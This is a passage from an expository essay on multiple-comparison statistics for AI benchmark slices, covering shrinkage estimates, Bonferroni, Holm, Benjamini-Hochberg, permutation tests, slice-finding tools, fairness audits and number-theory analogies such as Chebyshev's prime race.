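Their third example is closer to the problem of small slices. Four models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test of AI assistants that use tools, usually ten times per task. Most tasks were either always solved or always failed, whereas a simple binomial model predicts more results in between. The researchers therefore added a beta distribution, which lets success rates vary more widely than the other effects predict, and the fit improved. In this version, more reasoning effort appeared to help o3-mini at every level of difficulty and o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

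The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a similar method in NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks. Hierarchical statistical models and simple averages gave similar estimates of true accuracy, which the report calls "generalized accuracy", but the hierarchical models gave narrower intervals. This gain depends on extra assumptions about the data and disappears if those assumptions are badly wrong.

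According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, chemistry was particularly hard for the 22 models as a group on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A report on any one model might have listed chemistry as a weakness, though that model could have been as good at it as the others. The difficulty labels that question writers assigned were also only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so a slice of "hard" questions may not be hard for a model.

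In the other example, the models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. One task involved reading small tables of data about penguins, and the other involved judging whether formal arguments were valid. The models were more consistent when they answered the same penguin question repeatedly, but their results varied more across different penguin questions. Repeating the same questions would therefore steady the formal-argument score more than the penguin score, which would be steadier with new questions added.

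### When a slice really is exceptional

Shrinkage can hide the slices that matter most. In the earlier example, a model refuses dangerous requests in 49 categories but complies in the fiftieth. Suppose it refuses only 4 of the 20 requests in that category, while its true refusal rates in the others average 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Kelley's formula estimates its true refusal rate in the fiftieth category at 66%. A model with that true rate would refuse 4 or fewer of 20 requests only about once in 25,000 tests. The formula gives this implausible estimate because it uses a standard deviation that describes the other 49 categories but not this one.

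A better model allows for outliers. Suppose 98% of slices follow the same distribution as before, and the other 2% are equally likely to have any true accuracy from 0 to 100%. We then use each slice's score to estimate how likely the slice is to belong to each group.

| Score on 20 items | Kelley's formula | Allowing for outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 85% |
| 60% | 75% | 75% |
| 40% | 70% | 52% |
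| 20% | 66% | 23% |

The estimate for contract law hardly changes, because a score of 60% is not unusual enough to suggest an outlier. The estimate for the dangerous category falls to 23%, close to its score. For a slice that scores 40%, both explanations are plausible, and the estimate of 52% is a compromise that may be wrong under either one, so such a slice needs more items.

Educational testing has an older and cruder version of this idea. The objective performance index, which Wendy Yen introduced in 1987, is usually a weighted average of the subscore and a prediction of it from the whole test. If the two differ significantly, the index uses the raw subscore alone. Sinharay and colleagues point out that the prediction assumes the test measures a single ability, so it may be inaccurate in the cases where subscores are most useful.

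When slices are small, the assumed spread between them can determine the estimates. In their examples, Luettgau and colleagues first assume that the standard deviation between domains is probably around 0.1 or less in log-odds, or about 1.6 percentage points at an accuracy of 80%. Their thousands of answers easily outweighed this assumption, but fifty slices of 20 items usually would not. An evaluator who used the same assumption with such slices would put contract law at about 79% even if the true standard deviation between subjects were 5 points. Evaluators should therefore state the spread they assume and show how the estimates change when it is larger.

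Reporting raw scores next to shrunken ones shows readers how much the analysis changed each score. If all slices have the same number of items and are shrunk towards the same average, their order stays the same, so contract law is still the first subject to retest. With unequal slices, the order can change. Given the same spread of 5 points, a score of 40% on five items moves to 77%, while a score of 70% on 100 items moves only to 74%. The larger slice is more likely to be a real weakness, although its raw score is 30 points higher.

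The best single estimate may also be the wrong number to base a decision on. In the example without outliers, there is about a 14% chance that the model's true accuracy on contract law is below 70%. That may be acceptable for a study aid, but a law firm might want more evidence before relying on the model. For a category of dangerous requests, even a small chance of a low refusal rate could justify further tests.

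No statistical model can supply information that 20 items don't contain. If a subject's true accuracy is 65%, the average estimate from 20 items is 76%, and allowing for outliers barely changes it because the subject's scores will rarely look extreme enough to be treated as outliers. With 100 items the average estimate falls to 71%, and with 1,000 it is within a point of the true accuracy.

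## Tests that account for every slice examined

Shrinkage improves the estimate for each slice, but an evaluator who publishes a list of weak subjects also needs a rule for which subjects to include. The usual 5% threshold is too lenient for 50 slices, as the example of the invented model showed. Statisticians have developed several stricter rules with different guarantees.

### Bonferroni and Holm

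The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 50 slices and an overall limit of 5%, a result on one slice counts as significant only if its p-value is 0.1% or less. The chance of at least one false positive is then at most 5%, because it can't exceed the sum of 50 separate chances of 0.1%, even if the slices overlap.

If the evaluators look only for weaknesses, the p-value is the chance that a slice with a true accuracy of 80% would get the observed score or lower. That chance is 0.26% for 10 right answers out of 20 and 0.06% for 9, so the evaluators may report only slices with 9 or fewer right. Contract law, with 12, is well above the cut-off. The invented model has a 2.8% chance of producing at least one slice that low. This is less than the permitted 5% because the number of right answers has to be a whole number.

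Under the same test, the evaluators could never report astronomy as a strength, however good the model was at it, because the slice has only 20 items. Even a perfect score would have a p-value of 1.2%, more than ten times the threshold. A slice needs at least 31 items for a perfect score to pass.

Sture Holm published an improvement in 1979:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 5%/50, the next with 5%/49, the next with 5%/48, and so on.
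3. Stop at the first p-value that is above its threshold, and report the slices before it.

Holm's procedure also keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. Suppose *k* of the slices have no real difference. When the procedure reaches the first of them, it has tested at most 50 − *k* others, so the threshold is at most 5%/*k*. A false positive can therefore occur only if at least one of these *k* slices has a p-value of 5%/*k* or less. The chance of that is at most 5%/*k* for each slice, so it is at most 5% for all *k* together.

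Holm's procedure flags every result that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more, but it rarely helps with slices this small. It would flag a subject with 10 right answers out of 20 only if it had already flagged 31 other subjects.

Holm's procedure and Bonferroni's correction must both count every comparison tested. Chandrahas applied Holm's procedure to nine models' published MMLU scores and corrected for all 36 pairs of models, although his table shows only the eight pairs of neighbors in the ranking. Three of those eight gaps were not significant, including a 1.3-point gap on 14,042 questions. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and found at least one false difference 19.2% of the time without correction and 4.2% of the time with Bonferroni's correction. With six real models, five of 15 differences were significant before correction and three afterwards.

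### Benjamini-Hochberg

Someone with a long list of possible weaknesses may accept a few false ones as long as most are real. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. Their procedure, with a limit of 10%, works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the smallest a threshold of 10% × 1/50, the next 10% × 2/50, the next 10% × 3/50, and so on.
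3. Find the last p-value on the list that is at or below its threshold. Report that slice and every slice before it.

The procedure's cut-off depends on how many slices have low scores. It reports a single weak slice only if that slice has 9 or fewer right answers, as with Bonferroni. It reports two slices if both have 10 or fewer, five if all have 11 or fewer, and 17 if all have 12 or fewer. Many low scores together are hard to explain by chance, so the procedure requires less evidence for each one.

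If no slice has a real difference, every finding is false, so the false discovery rate is the chance of reporting any finding, about 3% for the invented model. If some differences are real, the procedure allows more false positives than Holm's. *Why Prompt Optimization Works* gives this leniency as the reason the procedure is popular in exploratory work, where researchers want to find as much as they can. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses the procedure for such work.

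Real findings also make it easier for false ones to pass. Suppose the model is so bad at 16 subjects that they are certain to be on the list, and its true accuracy is 80% on the other 34. Any of those 34 in which it gets 12 or fewer questions right will then join the list. On average about one will, so about 6% of the list is false. That is within the limit, but the false entry may be the one that interests readers most. The guarantee covers the average over many whole lists, so it no longer holds if someone publishes only selected entries.

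### Comparing with the largest shuffled difference

Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary when slices overlap, because it counts two nearly identical slices as two separate chances of a false positive. A permutation test uses the actual overlap:

1. Calculate how far each slice's score is from the score on the rest of the benchmark.
2. Shuffle the right and wrong marks among the 1,000 items, leaving every item in its slices.
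3. Recalculate all the differences and write down only the largest.
4. Repeat the shuffle several thousand times.
5. Report a slice if its real difference is larger than the largest difference in at least 95% of the shuffles.

The shuffles show how extreme the most extreme slice tends to be when slice membership is unrelated to scores. Two slices that share most of their items also share most of their chance variation in every shuffle, so the test automatically allows for the overlap.

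For 50 separate slices, this kind of test for weaknesses gives the same cut-off as Bonferroni, 9 right out of 20. If the 50 slices are 10 slices listed five times each, the test's cut-off rises to 10, because only 10 different slices could score low by chance, while Bonferroni's stays at 9.

If slices differ in size, the evaluators should first divide each difference by its standard error. Otherwise the largest shuffled difference will usually come from a tiny slice, which makes the threshold too high for large slices. The evaluators should also keep questions about the same contract together when they shuffle, or they will underestimate the size of chance differences.

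The 5% limit strictly applies when no slice has a real difference. If some do, whether the limit holds depends on further conditions, partly because the shuffle spreads the weak slices' errors over all the others.

Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf developed a stepwise version, which removes the slices that have already passed and compares each remaining slice with the largest differences among those that remain. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which this method does well when many comparisons are related, as when an evaluator compares all 780 pairs of 40 model-and-prompt combinations. Arawjo recommends it only for 30 items or more because it is unstable with fewer. His simulations compared models and prompts on the same items, so the 30-item minimum is only a rough guide for slices.

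### Confirmation on new items

All these methods require evaluators to know the family of comparisons. Evaluators often don't, as with the leap-year pattern they noticed while reading errors. They can still test such a pattern on items that weren't used in the search.

The invented model has a 3.2% chance of getting 12 or fewer of 20 new contract-law questions right, however many slices the evaluators examined first, because that search can't affect its luck on new questions. The evaluators must choose the slice, the test and the number of questions before seeing the new results. They must also correct for the number of patterns they test on the new questions, but testing two patterns requires a much smaller correction than testing 50.

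Evaluators can set aside part of the existing benchmark as a holdout without writing new items, but this leaves fewer items for the search. If they split each slice in half, they have 10 items for finding weak subjects and 10 for checking them. A reasonable test is to count a subject as weak if the model gets 5 or fewer of the 10 checking items right. A model with a true accuracy of 80% in the subject would score that low 3.3% of the time. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would do so only 37% of the time, and the subject would first have to look weak on the other 10 items.

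Writing new questions takes more work, but the evaluators need them only for the slices with suspicious scores. By the normal approximation, about 30 new questions give an 80% chance of confirming that a subject with a true accuracy of 60% is below 80%. Because the new questions may be harder than the old ones, the evaluators can also write new questions for a few other subjects and mix them all together, or check that other models score no lower on the new questions than on the old ones.

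A holdout becomes a less reliable check with reuse. Suppose contract law passes on the holdout, and the evaluators then try contracts with penalty clauses, contracts over 500 words and contracts between companies on the same items. They use each failed attempt to choose what to try next, so the holdout becomes part of the search. Developers can cause the same problem by using holdout scores to choose between versions of a model. Randomly splitting the same items again doesn't fix this, because the evaluators have already seen the results.

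### Tools that search for slices

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, software that automates much of the search for groups of examples with unusually many errors, such as people in Germany with a bachelor's degree. The software starts with groups defined by one property and adds a second or third only when the larger group shows no problem. It reports a group if the difference in errors is statistically significant and reasonably large.

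The number of groups Slice Finder will test isn't known in advance, so Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg are awkward to use. Slice Finder uses alpha-investing instead. The search begins with a budget for false positives. Each test uses some or all of the budget, and each significant finding adds to it. Slice Finder tests large groups first and risks the whole budget each time, on the assumption that most real problems will appear early.

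Chung and colleagues list the five worst groups that one of their search methods found among 30,000 people in census data. One of these groups contains seven people and another contains five. The researchers did not use the safeguard for that part of the study and instead assumed that every group was statistically significant.

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, present a faster tool that is certain to find the groups with the highest scores on a formula combining error rate and size. With *w* as the weight on errors, the formula is

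*w* × (error rate in the group / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − *w*) × (total items / items in the group − 1)

SliceLine doesn't correct for the number of groups. By default it requires at least 32 items per group, and Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that this minimum and human inspection of the results make false discoveries unlikely. The default would exclude every 20-item slice in the invented benchmark. Even without that minimum, contract law would get a positive score only if *w* were above 0.98, because the slice has twice the usual error rate but a fiftieth of the items.

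A minimum group size limits the noise in each group but not the number of groups. With 41 yes-or-no properties, there are 85,280 ways to choose three and specify yes or no for each. Language models extend the search further. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses one to sort examples by any criterion a user can describe, so testing a new idea takes almost no effort. Such tools are good at proposing groups, but a separate step is needed to decide which ones to report.

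### JANUS

JANUS, a procedure from Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) in *Measurement Under Selection*, starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. It divides the items into a search half and a holdout half. For each property, it subtracts the error rate on items without the property from the error rate on items with it.

JANUS then makes "decoys" by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the items in the search half. A decoy has as many yes labels as the original but can be related to the errors only by chance. Suppose there are *L* real properties and *K* decoys, and that *R* real properties and *D* decoys have differences at least as large as some threshold. The estimated share of false positives among the real properties that pass is

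(*L*/*K*) × *D* / *R*

JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at 10% or less. Each property that passes must then show a difference in the same direction, of at least 10 percentage points, on the holdout.

Repantis and colleagues first tried this on 160 questions of their own, which they gave to Claude Haiku 4.5. Each question asked for a renewal code in a set of linked tables. In half the questions, the model could look up the code directly from a project's name. In the other half, it had to find the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the code. The researchers also varied four other features, including whether similar names appeared in the tables. The model got 102 questions right. JANUS confirmed six of ten candidate patterns.

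| Property of the question | Errors with it | Errors without it | Difference in search half | Difference in holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain of lookups | 65% | 7.5% | +67 points | +48 points |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, similar names | 70% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, similar names | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
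| Long chain, tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the end of the tables | 22.5% | 50% | −25 | −30 |

The first five patterns are really one, as Repantis and colleagues point out. The percentages imply that 52 of the 58 errors were on long chains, so almost any group made up only of long chains will have a high error rate. On long chains, the model got 23 of 40 questions wrong with running text and 29 of 40 with ordinary tables, yet the fifth pattern could easily mislead a reader into thinking that running text makes long chains harder. JANUS checks whether a pattern is likely to be due to chance, but not whether its description names the right cause.

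The researchers then tested samples from two public benchmarks. MuSiQue has questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2 has questions about long documents. The model answered 84 of 150 MuSiQue questions and 56 of 115 LongBench v2 questions correctly. None of the seven candidate properties for MuSiQue or the 41 for LongBench v2 passed the test in the search half.

One of the groups SliceLine found in the same results, a set of LongBench v2 questions defined by three properties, had a 93% error rate, compared with 51% overall. JANUS didn't test that pattern, because its list contained single properties and not combinations of three. With so many possible combinations, the pattern could have arisen by chance, so it needs to be tested on new questions before anyone reports it.

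In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, error rates in the search half differed by at least 10 points for 20 of 34 properties. The only property with a p-value below 5% was a high density of names and similar phrases, which went with an error rate 36 points lower. On the holdout, the difference shrank to 5 points. Applying the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to the search half would already have ruled this property out.

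JANUS had no clear advantage over the older Benjamini-Hochberg method. With the same holdout check, Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% confirmed the same six patterns as JANUS in the researchers' own test and none in the public benchmarks. At 5%, it confirmed two of the six, and a permutation test based on the largest shuffled difference confirmed three.

The researchers also measured false reports by shuffling the errors 50,000 times, so any pattern JANUS confirmed was false. In a separate simulation, they planted one real pattern and counted how often JANUS confirmed it.

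| Setting | False report, Benjamini-Hochberg | False report, JANUS | JANUS confirms a real 15-point difference | Difference that JANUS confirms 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own test | 1.4% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 1.6% | 2.6% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 1.4% | 8.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

JANUS did worst on LongBench v2 because it had only 100 decoys for 41 properties. Each decoy that passes a threshold counts as 0.41 of a false positive, so when fewer than five real properties pass, even one passing decoy makes JANUS reject the threshold. But if no decoys pass, it estimates that none of the findings are false. A single real property can therefore reach the holdout just by beating all 100 decoys, and one of the 41 will quite often do so by luck. With 1,000 decoys, the rate of false reports after the holdout check fell from 8.4% to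 3.7%.

Repantis and colleagues conclude that their results on the public benchmarks can't rule out real differences of moderate size. The simulation also favored JANUS because each property applied to about half the items. A slice with only 2% of the items would be much harder to confirm. Because JANUS requires a holdout difference of at least 10 points, it would usually reject a real difference of 5 points, no matter how many items the slice had.

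### Real weaknesses that the tests miss

Stricter tests also miss more real weaknesses. The next table shows how often evaluators would report a weak subject with 20 items if the other subjects have a true accuracy of 80%. The evaluators either choose the subject in advance and report it if 12 or fewer answers are right, or search all 50 subjects and report any with 9 or fewer right.

| True accuracy of the weak subject | Chosen in advance | Bonferroni with 50 slices |
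|---|---|---|
| 70% | 23% | 2% |
| 65% | 40% | 5% |
| 60% | 58% | 13% |
| 50% | 87% | 41% |
| 40% | 98% | 76% |

A model that scores 60% in one subject and 80% elsewhere makes mistakes twice as often in that subject, yet the Bonferroni test misses the weakness about seven times out of eight. Raising the test's power to 80% would take about 68 items in the slice by the bell-curve approximation, and somewhat more in practice because the cut-off has to be a whole number. The evaluators don't know which subject is weak, so they would need about 3,400 items across all 50 subjects.

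Evaluators need far fewer items if they search leniently and then confirm strictly. Suppose they retest every subject with 13 or fewer right out of 20. A subject with a true accuracy of 60% has a 75% chance of being retested, and about four ordinary subjects will also score that low by chance. If the evaluators write about 60 new items for each of these five subjects and apply a Bonferroni correction for five tests, they will confirm the weak subject about two times out of three across both stages. This requires about 300 new items on top of the original 1,000.

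Demographic groups are often too small for any of these tests. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) audited a system that flags harmful TikTok videos. Of their 790 clips, only the 200 harmless ones could show whether the system wrongly flags some languages more than others. Only 12 of these were in the smallest group, clips whose language the software could not identify. The system wrongly flagged two of the 12 (16.7%) and four of the 46 harmless English clips (8.7%).

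The 8-point gap was not significant (p = 0.59). Subasi and Chudziak estimate that the test had about an 11% chance of detecting a real gap that size. They estimate that 80% power would require a gap of roughly 36 to 41 points, or more after Holm's correction. The result for the smallest group is consistent with a true rate of wrongful flagging anywhere from 5% to 45%. An auditor who reported "no significant difference between groups" would be correct, but many readers would take it to mean that the system is fair.

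The researchers also used the same clips to examine an earlier stage of the system. The system cuts off the text from each video at a fixed length, and Vietnamese takes up more of that length than English. The typical Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text and the typical English clip 76%, a difference that narrowly remained significant after Holm's correction. This comparison could use harmful clips as well as harmless ones. The result gives the developers something specific to fix and retest, but it doesn't show that the system treats Vietnamese speakers worse, because the lost text might not affect its decisions.

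A significance test alone can't determine what to do about a gap. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) criticizes earlier auditing methods for reporting statistics without explaining when to fix a problem, monitor it, collect more data or leave it alone. That decision also depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. If overlooking a real weakness is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary retest, a retest is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real weakness is above 1 in 21, even if the slice's gap is far from statistically significant.

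### Flagging a slice and certifying it

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) describe tests that let an auditor flag a group on which the model does badly or certify one on which it does well enough. They require stronger evidence for certificates because they consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, since it leads people to believe that a harmful system is safe.

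Cherian and Candès flag groups using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flags that are false. The auditor first chooses a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, and tests whether each group's error rate exceeds the average by more than that. Without a tolerance, the auditor would flag trivial differences in a large enough data set. Cherian and Candès prove that, in large samples, the limit on false flags holds even for overlapping groups if each outcome is either right or wrong and the value used for comparison is known.

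The method for issuing certificates limits the chance that any of them is false. It resamples the data and sets the margins of error from the largest movement in any group's result, as in multiple comparisons with the best, but it scales the movements so that small groups don't dominate. All the margins then hold at once with, say, 95% probability. Like the permutation test, the method accounts for overlap between groups, so it is less conservative than the Bonferroni correction. It can also cover infinitely many groups, such as every possible range of ages.

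An audit applied the flagging method to COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The data covered 6,781 people in 48 groups defined by race, sex and age. Earlier work had found that COMPAS wrongly labeled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The audit flagged younger Black defendants, but it also flagged nearly every group of people under 25, which suggests that age was a large part of the problem.

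The guarantees are only approximate in small samples. In one simulation with 100 observations, the method issued at least one false certificate 14.5% of the time, above the intended limit of 10%. In another, it certified only 14.5% of the groups that qualified when it had 100 observations, and 71% when it had 1,600.

The distinction is still useful for small slices because it allows a third result. Suppose the evaluators of the invented model flag a subject if they can show that its true accuracy is below 80%, and certify it if they can show that it is above 70%. With Bonferroni's correction for 50 slices, they can flag a subject if the model gets 9 or fewer of 20 questions right, and certify it if the model gets all 20 right. With a score from 10 to 19, they can do neither. On average, 49 of the 50 subjects would fall in this range, and the evaluators should report them as undecided, not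 as satisfactory.

Rare dangerous behaviors are especially hard to rule out. If a model refuses all 20 dangerous requests in a category, it could still comply with up to 14% of such requests at the usual 95% confidence. A model that complies with 1% of them has only an 18% chance of complying at least once in 20 tries. To show that the rate is below 1%, evaluators need 299 independent requests with no failures. To show this for 50 categories at once with Bonferroni's correction, they need 688 in each, or 34,400 in total.

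Finding a danger can take much less evidence than ruling one out. If a developer says that its model never gives instructions for making a nerve agent, one verified set of instructions disproves the claim, however many categories the testers searched. Corrections for multiple comparisons matter when testers ask whether a model fails more often in one category than in others, because one failure in 20 could easily be due to chance.

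## Where benchmarks differ from number theory

Every test for slices assumes that chance affects the score. The contract law score was 60% on the first 20 questions and could easily be 85% on the next 20. Guy's patterns involve no chance. 641 always divides 2³² + 1, and six points on a circle always give 31 pieces.

### Coincidence without randomness

Mathematicians still call some facts coincidences. The number *e* begins 2.718281828, so the block 1828 appears twice in a row. In *Opinion 90*, Zeilberger (2008) gives this as an example of something true "Just Because!" The digits could not have been different, so the repetition isn't an accident in the way a run of heads is.

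Marc Lange's *What Are Mathematical Coincidences?* (2010) argues that the parts of a mathematical coincidence have no common explanation, even if they follow from the same facts. Both blocks of digits follow from the definition of *e*, but as far as anyone knows, nothing in the definition makes them match. Lange also separates coincidences from patterns that mislead. The circle puzzle fools people because its first five answers double, but a single argument about choosing at most four things explains all five, so on Lange's account the doubling is probably not a coincidence.

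Lange's definition of coincidence fits benchmarks well. Suppose the evaluators read the invented model's eight wrong answers on contract law. One is wrong because the model misread a date, another because it overlooked the word "not", and a third because it failed to recall a rule about deposits. If the causes of the eight errors have nothing to do with each other or with contracts, the low score is a coincidence. A real weakness would be a shared cause, such as trouble following references between clauses, and it would produce more errors on new contracts.

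Mathematicians disagree about how common coincidences are. Gowers (2023) defends a "no-miracle" principle that a surprising and reasonably natural mathematical statement will not be true without a reason. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) explains how he applies this to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The primes follow statistical laws that imply the conjecture, so a counterexample would be an outrageous coincidence unless it had a hidden reason, which mathematicians would probably have found by now. Gowers concludes that we should believe the conjecture even without a proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) goes further and predicts that mathematicians will eventually explain every numerical regularity they observe, as they already have for most of the well-studied ones.

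Zeilberger calls this faith in reasons a kind of religion. He believes that truths without a reason are as common as truths with one. His main example is Ira Gessel's conjecture that a simple formula counts certain walks on a grid. Zeilberger, Manuel Kauers and Christoph Koutschan proved it with a computer. Zeilberger offered $100 for a short proof that didn't use a computer, hoping nobody would ever claim it. Alin Bostan, Irina Kurkova and Kilian Raschel later found a human proof, though not a short one.

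Nobody can settle this dispute by counting, because there is no list of all the patterns that mathematicians might have noticed. A benchmark has a known number of slices, so we can calculate how likely a low score is to appear by chance. The invented model has an 80% chance of scoring 60% or lower on at least one of its 50 slices by chance alone. Gowers's principle may be a good guide to natural statements about numbers, but an evaluator who applied it to the lowest of 50 scores would usually be wrong.

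### More items and larger numbers

An evaluator who doubts the contract-law score can write more questions of the same kind. With 400 questions, the standard error would fall from 8.9 points to 2. Mathematicians can't get more small numbers in this way, because there are only nine positive whole numbers below 10. To check a pattern further, they have to use larger numbers, which differ from small ones in known ways.

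Some evaluators do have a fixed or limited supply of test items. There were only 30 AIME problems in 2022, and nobody can add to them. Few people may be able to write good questions in a language with few speakers, and a single long task for an AI agent can be expensive to build and run.

The numbers that would expose a false pattern may also be too large to check. Carl Friedrich Gauss's estimate of the number of primes up to *x* is slightly too high at every *x* for which anyone has calculated the true count. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914, without calculating an example, that the estimate is too low for infinitely many *x*. *Prime Number Races*, by Granville and Martin, reports that this probably first happens near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, while direct counts had reached only about 10²².

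### What one counterexample can do

A claim about all whole numbers is false if it fails once. Baker (2024), in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics*, recounts how George Pólya counted the prime factors of the first 1,500 numbers. At every point, at least half of the numbers so far had an odd number of prime factors (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). In 1919 he conjectured that this always holds. It first fails at 906,150,257.

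Such mistakes still happen. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), an account of joint mathematical work by people and machines, lists several proposed laws that each held for five consecutive values but are false. It warns that this way of working typically fails by producing a plausible wrong answer.

One right answer on contract law does not refute the claim that a model is weak there, since a model with a true accuracy of 60% gets most questions right. More questions can't prove the claim either. Going from 20 questions to 2,000 shrinks the 95% interval from about 40 points wide to about 4, but no number of questions shrinks it to zero. Only a claim that a model *never* does something can be refuted by a single counterexample, as Pólya's conjecture could, and few claims about slices take that form.

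### The prime number race

Number theory has claims about tendencies too, and one of them is often given as an example of Guy's law. Every odd prime has the form 4*k* + 1 or 4*k* + 3. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that the second form seemed to have more primes. Up to 100, there are 13 primes of the second form and 11 of the first. The ratio of the two counts tends to 1, but that doesn't determine which count is usually larger.

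As Granville and Martin describe, the primes of the form 4*k* + 3 are never behind those of the form 4*k* + 1 until 26,861, where the 4*k* + 1 primes take the lead by one. They lose it at the next prime, 26,863, and don't lead again until 616,841. The Prime Pages entry *law of small numbers* wrongly says that the pattern holds for the first 25,000 primes, because 26,861 is only the 2,946th prime. Littlewood proved that each form takes the lead infinitely often.

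In an ordinary significance test, the whole pattern would have looked like chance. Up to 100,000 the count is 4,808 to 4,783, a lead of 25. If each of these 9,591 primes had been assigned to one of the two forms by a fair coin toss, the typical lead would be about 98. But the lead has a cause, and primes divide between the two forms far more evenly than coin tosses would divide them, so a standard error based on coin tosses is useless here.

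Squares of primes cause the lead. In calculations that go back to Bernhard Riemann, the two forms have roughly equal totals when powers of primes are counted along with primes, and the square of a prime counts as half a prime. The square of an odd number has the form 4*k* + 1, so these squares make up part of the total for that form, which therefore has fewer primes. The shortfall is about half the number of primes up to √*x*, or roughly √*x* / ln *x*. This gives a lead of 27 at 100,000 and 72 at a million. The actual leads are 25 and 147.

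The lead swings widely around this value, and the swings have a formula:

lead / (√*x* / ln *x*) ≈ 1 + 2 × the sum of sin(γ ln *x*) / γ over all γ

The 1 comes from the squares. The numbers γ come from the function *L*(*s*) = 1 − 1/3^*s* + 1/5^*s* − 1/7^*s* + …, which equals zero at certain complex numbers ½ + *i*γ with γ above zero. Each γ contributes a wave, and primes of the form 4*k* + 1 take the lead when enough waves are low at once to outweigh the 1.

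The share of all *x* at which 4*k* + 3 leads, counted up to a limit, does not converge as the limit grows. Stanisław Knapowski and Pál Turán had conjectured in 1962 that it tends to 100%. Nine tenths of the numbers below a million are above 100,000, so the largest numbers dominate the count, and the share drops whenever 4*k* + 1 has just been ahead for a while.

In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak instead gave each *x* a weight of 1/*x*, so the numbers from 1,000 to 10,000 count as much as those from 10,000 to 100,000. This suits the waves, which repeat at regular intervals of ln *x*. On this logarithmic measure, 4*k* + 3 leads 99.59% of the time. This fits well with the known results up to twenty billion, where 4*k* + 1 leads for at most 0.33% of the race on the same measure, calculated from the stretches that Granville and Martin list.

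*Prime number races for elliptic curves over function fields* (2015) states the two assumptions behind Rubinstein and Sarnak's result. Under the generalized Riemann hypothesis, all the relevant zeros have real part ½, as the formula requires. The linear independence hypothesis rules out equations with whole-number coefficients among the γs, such as one γ being the sum of two others. The waves then drift in and out of step as if they had independent random starting points, so we can calculate how often they outweigh the 1.

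The generalized Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem for Dirichlet *L*-functions, the family that includes *L*(*s*). Levent Alpöge announced the proof, which he found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, on November 20, 2026. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein, of the 1994 result, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his own check of all 175,187 files finished the next day with no errors.

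The linear independence hypothesis remains unproved. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a guide to the files, states the theorem as every zero with a real part strictly between 0 and 1 having real part ½. This fixes the real parts of the zeros but not how the γs are related to each other. The figure of 99.59% is therefore still conditional, but on one assumption instead of two.

The tendency itself no longer depends on either assumption. With the generalized Riemann hypothesis proved, the formula holds and each wave averages to zero on the logarithmic measure, so the average lead of 4*k* + 3, in units of √*x* / ln *x*, is 1. *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence* (2025) also explains a version of the bias without the second assumption, using weighted counts of primes.

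Someone who learned only that the pattern breaks at 26,861 might dismiss it as a false pattern, like the doubling circle pieces, and miss a real tendency. Claims about slices are always about tendencies. If the model were weak in contract law, it would still do well on some sets of 20 questions. Those results would not disprove the weakness, just as the exception at 26,861 does not disprove Chebyshev's bias.

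### Noisy slices and biased slices

Primes and squares are consistently more common among small numbers than among large ones. The score on a small random slice of a benchmark may be far from the true accuracy, but the errors have no consistent direction and average out to zero over many such slices.

In 2007 Baker argued that checking cases gives no support to a claim about every whole number, because people can check only fairly small numbers and size is known to matter. Baker now thinks that this bias makes the evidence stronger. If 1,000 professional athletes all stay within a supposed limit on human strength, that is better evidence for the limit than if 1,000 randomly chosen people do. In his view, the numbers up to 1,000 are like the athletes because they include so many of the exceptional cases. For example, 2 is the only even prime, and 0, 1 and 144 are the only squares among the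 Fibonacci numbers.

This is persuasive for claims that would fail at an unusual number. It is less persuasive for Pólya's conjecture or the prime race, which concern running totals and fail only when slow oscillations in those totals happen to align. Both claims hold for every number from 2 to 1,000.

Some benchmark slices are like Baker's athletes. If experts write 20 requests designed to trick a model into giving dangerous help, and it refuses them all, that is better evidence of safety than 20 refusals of ordinary dangerous requests. But if it refuses only 12, its 60% refusal rate is not an estimate of how often it would refuse dangerous requests in normal use.

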